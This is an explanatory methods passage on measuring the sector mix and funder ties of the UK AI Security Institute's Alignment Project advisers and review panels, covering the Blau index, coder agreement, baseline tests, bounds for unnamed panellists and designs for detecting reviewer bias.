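An outsider with a list of names can measure a panel's composition by recording each person's sector and ties and comparing the totals with a baseline. Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic, and two careful people can get very different results from the same list. The Alignment Project is a good case to practise on because AISI has named seven expert advisers and all of the project's backers.

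### Choosing the group

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the seven advisers as guiding the project's direction, not as scoring proposals. AISI may have picked the unnamed reviewers quite differently, so the advisers' composition can't be used to estimate the reviewers' composition.

In *How to apply*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promises successful applicants support from researchers "drawn from our expert advisors and aligned domain specialists". If AISI meant these seven advisers, some of them may work with grantees, but only after the awards.

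The list should also date from when the group did the work in question. For a review panel, that is the day it met. For advisers on direction, it is probably the months in which AISI was writing the call, but AISI has not published a list for that period. At the launch in July 2025, the UK government named four board members: Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. In February 2026, it listed seven. The board may already have had more than four members at the launch, because the announcement introduced the names with the word "including".

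### Coding sectors

The simplest rule assigns each person to the sector of their main employer. By this rule, five of the advisers are academics: Lincoln at Boston University, Marcelo Mattar at New York University, Goldwasser at Berkeley, Bengio at Montréal and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, a company. The project's website has "TBC", presumably "to be confirmed", after Levine's name, but the government's February list does not, so a February count should include Levine.

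A sector's share is the number of people in it divided by the size of the group. Academics make up 5/7 of the advisers, or 71%, and the other two sectors 1/7 each. The Blau index, named after the sociologist Peter Blau, combines the shares into one number:

Blau index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where each p is one sector's share. The index is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the same person allowed to come up twice, produce people from different sectors. For the advisers it is 1 − (25 + 1 + 1)/49 = 22/49, or about 0.45. A group from a single sector has an index of 0. Seven people spread as evenly as possible over four sectors would have an index of 36/49, or about 0.73.

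The index does not depend on which sector is largest. A panel of five company researchers, one academic and one non-profit head would also have an index of 0.45, so anyone who reports the index should report each sector's share with it. The index also doesn't measure ties, so a panel drawn evenly from four sectors would have a high index even if every member had a grant from the same foundation.

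Some advisers don't fit neatly into one sector. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company, and sits on a board at OpenAI. The website lists Levine as a "visiting" research scientist, which may mean Levine's main job is at a university. The table shows the result of each way of classifying them.

| Coding choice | Academics | Non-profit | Company | Blau index |
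|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main employer, as listed | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Only the four advisers named at launch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levine counted as an academic | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Bengio counted as a non-profit founder | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Bengio as a non-profit founder, Kolter as a company director | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.65 |

None of these choices is absurd, and the index runs from 0 to 0.65. The coder should therefore write the rule down before looking anybody up, and a second person should apply it separately. Suppose one coder uses the top row of the table and another uses the bottom row. They agree on five of the seven people, or 71%, but some of that agreement is luck, since both put most people in the academic column. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

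kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is (5 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2)/49, or about 39%, so kappa is about 0.53. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the coders should rewrite the rule before they use it on a list of 150 reviewers.

### Coding ties

For ties, the coder needs a grid with one row per person and one column per co-funder. Each cell should hold the kind of tie, its dates and the document that proves it. The coder also has to choose a period, such as the three years before the group did its work. The measure is then

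tied share = people with at least one tie to a co-funder in the period / people in the group

Kolter is employed as an academic, but he has documented ties to two of the project's co-funders. OpenAI (2024) announced in August 2024 that he was joining its board of directors. By September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he chaired the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that he sits only on the board of the Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

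Zico Kolter is also a grantee of Schmidt Sciences. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports that his grant funds research on why attacks designed for one AI model also work on others. Datadog's conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists him as a "Chief Expert" at Bosch, which is not one of the backers.

Kolter's role as an OpenAI director counts as a tie to a funder only from the date OpenAI became a co-funder, which was after the first round's expert review. A study of that round should therefore record only his tie to Schmidt Sciences, while a study of the project's board in late 2026 should record both. Kolter had been advising the project for almost seven months when OpenAI joined, but nothing on record shows whether he had any part in OpenAI's decision.

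Schmidt Sciences (2025) also wrote that it had supported Bengio's AI safety research. It gave no date, but it was founded in 2024, so the support probably falls within a three-year period.

The other five advisers' listed jobs are all with organisations that do not back the project. Google DeepMind's parent company, for example, is not a listed backer. But a job title doesn't show who pays for someone's research, so a coder who has checked only job titles should enter "unknown" for these five rather than "none". On this evidence, at least two of the seven advisers (29%) are tied, and all seven could be. Of the four people named at launch, at least two (50%) are tied.

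The results also depend on several smaller decisions about what counts as a tie:

- **How far back to look.** The OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. With a three-year period, he would have had no tie to OpenAI in 2025 because of that job, and a very strong one by late 2026.
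- **Which organisations belong together.** Renaissance Philanthropy is listed as a backer, but OpenAI describes it as helping to administer OpenAI's own grant. A coder who treats the two as unrelated may count one relationship twice.
- **Whether help in kind counts.** Schmidt Sciences' programme funded 27 projects and offered them access to OpenAI's models. If free access is a tie, all 27 teams may have one to OpenAI.
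- **Whether investments count.** The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that companies might receive venture capital in exchange for shares. An investor with a stake in a reviewer's start-up has a closer tie to her than a foundation that once paid for her conference travel.

Searching by computer causes errors of its own. Christiano is an adviser at CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Alignment Project's backers include a different CAISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A program that matched acronyms would wrongly link him to the Canadian institute.

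Some influence leaves no tie of this kind. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post introducing the research agenda on the forum LessWrong, suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Redwood is Shlegeris's organisation. Either adviser's colleagues could therefore have influenced what people proposed, even if neither adviser has ever received anything from a backer. A coder could add a column for organisations that the call recommends, but should not count these recommendations towards the tied share, because being recommended by a funder is different from being paid by one.

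### Overlap between advisers and grantees

The overlap between a group and a programme's grantees can be expressed in two ways:

share of advisers with a grant = advisers who are also grantees / all advisers

share of grants going to advisers = grants to advisers or their organisations / all grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) included LawZero, whose founder Yoshua Bengio is one of the programme's advisers, among its 60 awards. If a founder counts as a grantee, at least one of the seven advisers (14%) has a grant, and at least one of the 60 grants (1.7%) went to an adviser's organisation. Both figures describe the same award, and either could mislead if quoted alone. A fair account would give both and state that AISI had published Bengio's role as an adviser.

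These are minimum figures until someone compares the other six advisers with AISI's full list of awardees, including team members as well as project leaders. University announcements can help. Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three professors on two projects, with Benjamin Van Roy on both, so counting people and counting projects give different totals. Counting institutions is even less precise. One of the earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants went to a team from Oxford, McGill and Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio has been scientific director, but calling it a grant to Bengio would overstate the connection.

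One overlap out of seven is also weak evidence of favouritism. About 7.5% of the Alignment Project's applications won. If all seven advisers' teams had applied, each with that chance of success, there would have been about a 42% chance of at least one winning. If only LawZero applied, the chance would be 7.5%, though a team founded by one of the world's best-known AI researchers could expect better odds on merit. AISI has not published how many advisers' teams applied.

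The same formulas can compare reviewers with past winners, so an outsider could check whether winners go on to judge later rounds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the names of the Systemic AI Safety Grants' project leaders, which anyone could compare with a later panel if AISI named one. The coder should also record which co-funder paid each winner. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project will each receive up to $165,000 a year through a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Two of the researchers work with Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and hold research chairs from CIFAR. If either later reviews for the Alignment Project, the coder should record a tie to the Canadian funders rather than to all sixteen backers.

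### Comparing a panel with a baseline

Suppose an outsider obtains the names of a 12-person panel and finds that seven members have ties to a co-funder. Suppose also that 30% of a large reviewer pool has ties. If the programme officer had picked 12 people from it at random, the chance of exactly k tied panellists would be

P(k) = C(12, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 12. Adding this up for k = 7 to 12 gives about 0.039, so a random draw would produce seven or more tied panellists about 4% of the time. The expected number is 3.6.

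This is a binomial test, which assumes that the pool is much larger than the panel. In a small pool, each tied person the officer picks leaves noticeably fewer tied people to pick from. If the pool were 40 people, 12 of them tied, the chance of seven or more tied people on the panel would be about 1.6%.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. All four shares in the table are invented, and the 25% and 35% come from the earlier example of conflict checks in a field of 400 experts.

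| Baseline | Tied share of the pool | Expected tied panellists out of 12 | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone qualified to review | 25% | 3.0 | 1.4% |
| The large pool above | 30% | 3.6 | 4% |
| Qualified people left after conflict checks | 35% | 4.2 | 8% |
| Authors of the field's best-known papers | 50% | 6.0 | 39% |

A critic could use the top row to call the panel stacked, and the funder could use the bottom row to call it typical. The right row depends on the question. To find out whether the programme officer preferred people with ties, the panel should be compared with the people she was allowed to invite, so the row after conflict checks is the best of the four. To find out whether the whole procedure, including its conflict rules, gives the funder's network a larger voice than it has in the field, the panel should be compared with everyone qualified.

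The bottom row is harder to justify. If the funder paid for much of the work in those papers, its earlier grants have already raised the baseline, and the test would miss the effect the outsider was looking for.

The coder has to search for the pool's ties as thoroughly as the panel's. People tend to spend an hour on each of 12 panellists and a minute on each of the 400 others. If the quick search finds only two-thirds of the ties, a pool that is really 30% tied will appear to be 20% tied. The calculated chance that a random panel of 12 has seven or more tied members then falls from 4% to 0.4%, which makes such a panel look more suspicious than it should.

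The better approach is to draw a random sample of the pool and search thoroughly for each person's ties. If 30 people in a sample of 100 have ties, the true share could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%. The chance of seven or more panellists having ties then lies between 0.5% and 14%, so even a careful baseline can be inconclusive.

Testing many co-funders separately makes a false alarm more likely. The Alignment Project has 15 co-funders besides AISI. If each test has a 4% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. The coder should either choose one co-funder in advance or report all 15 results.

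The test is also weak when the panel is small. Suppose a programme officer's habits mean that each panellist she invites has a 40% chance of being tied, compared with 30% in the pool. A panel of 12 would have seven or more tied members, the number needed to raise suspicion, only 16% of the time. For the 150 reviewers in the Systemic AI Safety Grants' sift, the comparable threshold would be about 55 tied reviewers, and the same habits would produce at least that many about 80% of the time. A preference is therefore easier to detect in the sift than on the panel, although funders are less likely to name sift reviewers.

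Even if random selection would be very unlikely to produce a panel with so many ties to the funder, this does not show that the officer favoured people because of their ties. Officers pick people who know the subject, and a funder that has paid for much of the research will have ties to many of them. An outsider can reduce this problem by comparing each panellist with people in the pool who have similar expertise, such as a similar number of papers on the same topic, but coding who counts as similar requires another judgement.

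### When names are missing

Most lists of panellists will be incomplete. If a panel has N members, of whom m are named and t of those named have ties, the tied share lies between two limits:

lowest possible share = t / N

highest possible share = (t + N − m) / N

The lower limit applies if none of the unnamed members has a tie, and the upper limit if all of them do. If a panel has 12 members, three of them named and one of those three tied, the tied share is between 1/12 (8%) and 10/12 (83%). The gap between the limits always equals the unnamed share of the panel, here 75%.

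If one in three named panellists has a tie, the share for the whole panel may be different, because the named panellists are not a random sample. Their names usually come from CVs, where academics list panel service more often than company researchers, whose ties an outsider most wants to count.

The limits also apply to the baseline test. If 30% of the pool is tied, a random draw of 12 people would include at least one tied person almost 99% of the time, and at least ten about 0.02% of the time. Three names are therefore consistent with both an ordinary panel and a very unusual one. But the outsider can sometimes tell whether most panellists are tied before the list is complete. Seven named members with ties are enough to establish a majority, and six without ties are enough to rule one out.

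A funder could narrow the limits without naming anyone. If it published that four of the 12 members had received money from a co-funder, an outsider would know that at least four had ties and would need to search only for other kinds of tie. For the Systemic AI Safety Grants, even the panel's size is unknown. AISI named the panel's chair, a company executive. If the panel had ten members, company staff made up between 10% and 100% of it.

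Unknown ties leave a range of possible results, just as unknown names do. All seven of the Alignment Project's advisers are named, but nobody has checked the grants of five of them, so the share with ties could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. A good report of any such count would therefore give the date of the list, the period searched, the rule for each kind of tie, the number of missing names, the number of "unknown" cells and the resulting lower and upper limits.

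### From composition to an effect on awards

A panel full of people with ties to a co-funder could still pick the same winners as any other panel. To show that reviewers' ties change awards, a researcher has to compare similar proposals that different people judged.

A panel's composition cannot be inferred from the list of winners alone. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the government reported winners in eight countries. Some countries may have had no winner because they sent few applications, but neither AISI nor the government gave the number of applications per country. A country that sent two applications, each with the average chance of success, would have had no winner about 86% of the time.

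**Comparing judges within one competition.** If several Research Sponsors covered the same subject at the Alignment Project's sift, and it was more or less chance which of them read an application, a researcher could compare the decisions of sponsors who had ties to a co-funder with the decisions of those who did not. The comparison has to separate three things: tied sponsors may be more generous to everyone, a topic may do well with every judge because the call asked for it, and tied sponsors may be especially generous to the co-funder's favourite topic. A simple equation does this:

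chance of being shortlisted = a + b × T + c × F + d × (T × F)

where T is 1 if the sponsor has a tie and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the proposal is on the co-funder's favourite topic and 0 otherwise. Suppose sponsors without ties shortlist 12% of proposals on the favoured topic and 10% of the rest, while tied sponsors shortlist 18% and 11%. Then a is 10%, b is 1 percentage point, c is 2 points, and d is (18 − 11) − (12 − 10) = 5 points. Only d is evidence that ties help the co-funder's priorities.

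One round would probably be too small to detect this. If the 800 applications split evenly into the four groups, chance would typically move d by almost 5 points in either direction. The test would reliably detect only a true effect of about 13 points or more, and AISI shortlisted only about 13% of all applications. If it used the sponsors' scores instead of their yes-or-no decisions, the same test could reliably detect a bonus of about 0.4 standard deviations, the size of the Swiss bonus from reviewers whom applicants had suggested.

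AISI has not published the sponsors' names, any scores, or which sponsor read which application. If it divided the short applications by subject, as it later did when assigning coaches, each subject may have had only one sponsor, which would make the comparison impossible.

Some proposals may have been judged first by outside reviewers and later by Research Sponsors, because AISI encouraged people rejected from the Systemic AI Safety Grants to reuse their applications for the Alignment Project. If sponsors funded a much larger share of the resubmitted proposals on AISI's own priorities than of the other resubmissions, it would suggest that the change of judges mattered. This would be weak evidence, because the two calls had different scopes and applicants may have rewritten their proposals in between. Some proposals had also presumably been rejected the first time through bad luck, so a few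 would succeed on the second try whoever judged them. Only AISI could match the two sets of applications.

Economists often study the effects of grants by comparing proposals just above and just below the funding cut-off. These proposals are nearly equal in quality, so any difference in what happens to them afterwards is mostly due to the grant. The comparison could show whether winning turns people into insiders, for example whether narrow winners later receive more money from a co-funder, or more invitations to review, than narrow losers do. It doesn't show whether the panel was biased.

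The method needs the scores of unsuccessful proposals. AISI told applicants that it would not give individual feedback to those who were unsuccessful, so a researcher could not get the scores from them. The Alignment Project may not have had a single cut-off, since each co-funder could apply its own criteria. The numbers are also small. If there were 15 narrow winners and 15 narrow losers, and about 30% of them went on to review for a funder, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups.

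A funder could avoid most of these difficulties by sending each proposal to one reviewer inside its network and one outside, each drawn at random from people competent to judge the proposal. If the two reviewers agreed as little as those in the UK Metascience Unit's trial did, about 80 proposals would be enough to detect whether the reviewers inside the network scored proposals 0.4 of a standard deviation higher on average. Showing that they did so only on their favoured topic would take about 160 proposals on that topic and 160 on others, or 640 reviews. The Systemic AI Safety Grants had more than 300 applications and probably needed more than 640 reviews anyway, so a competition of that size could run the experiment as part of its ordinary sift. The funder would have to classify its reviewers' ties itself before the sift began, because no public list of the reviewers exists at that stage.
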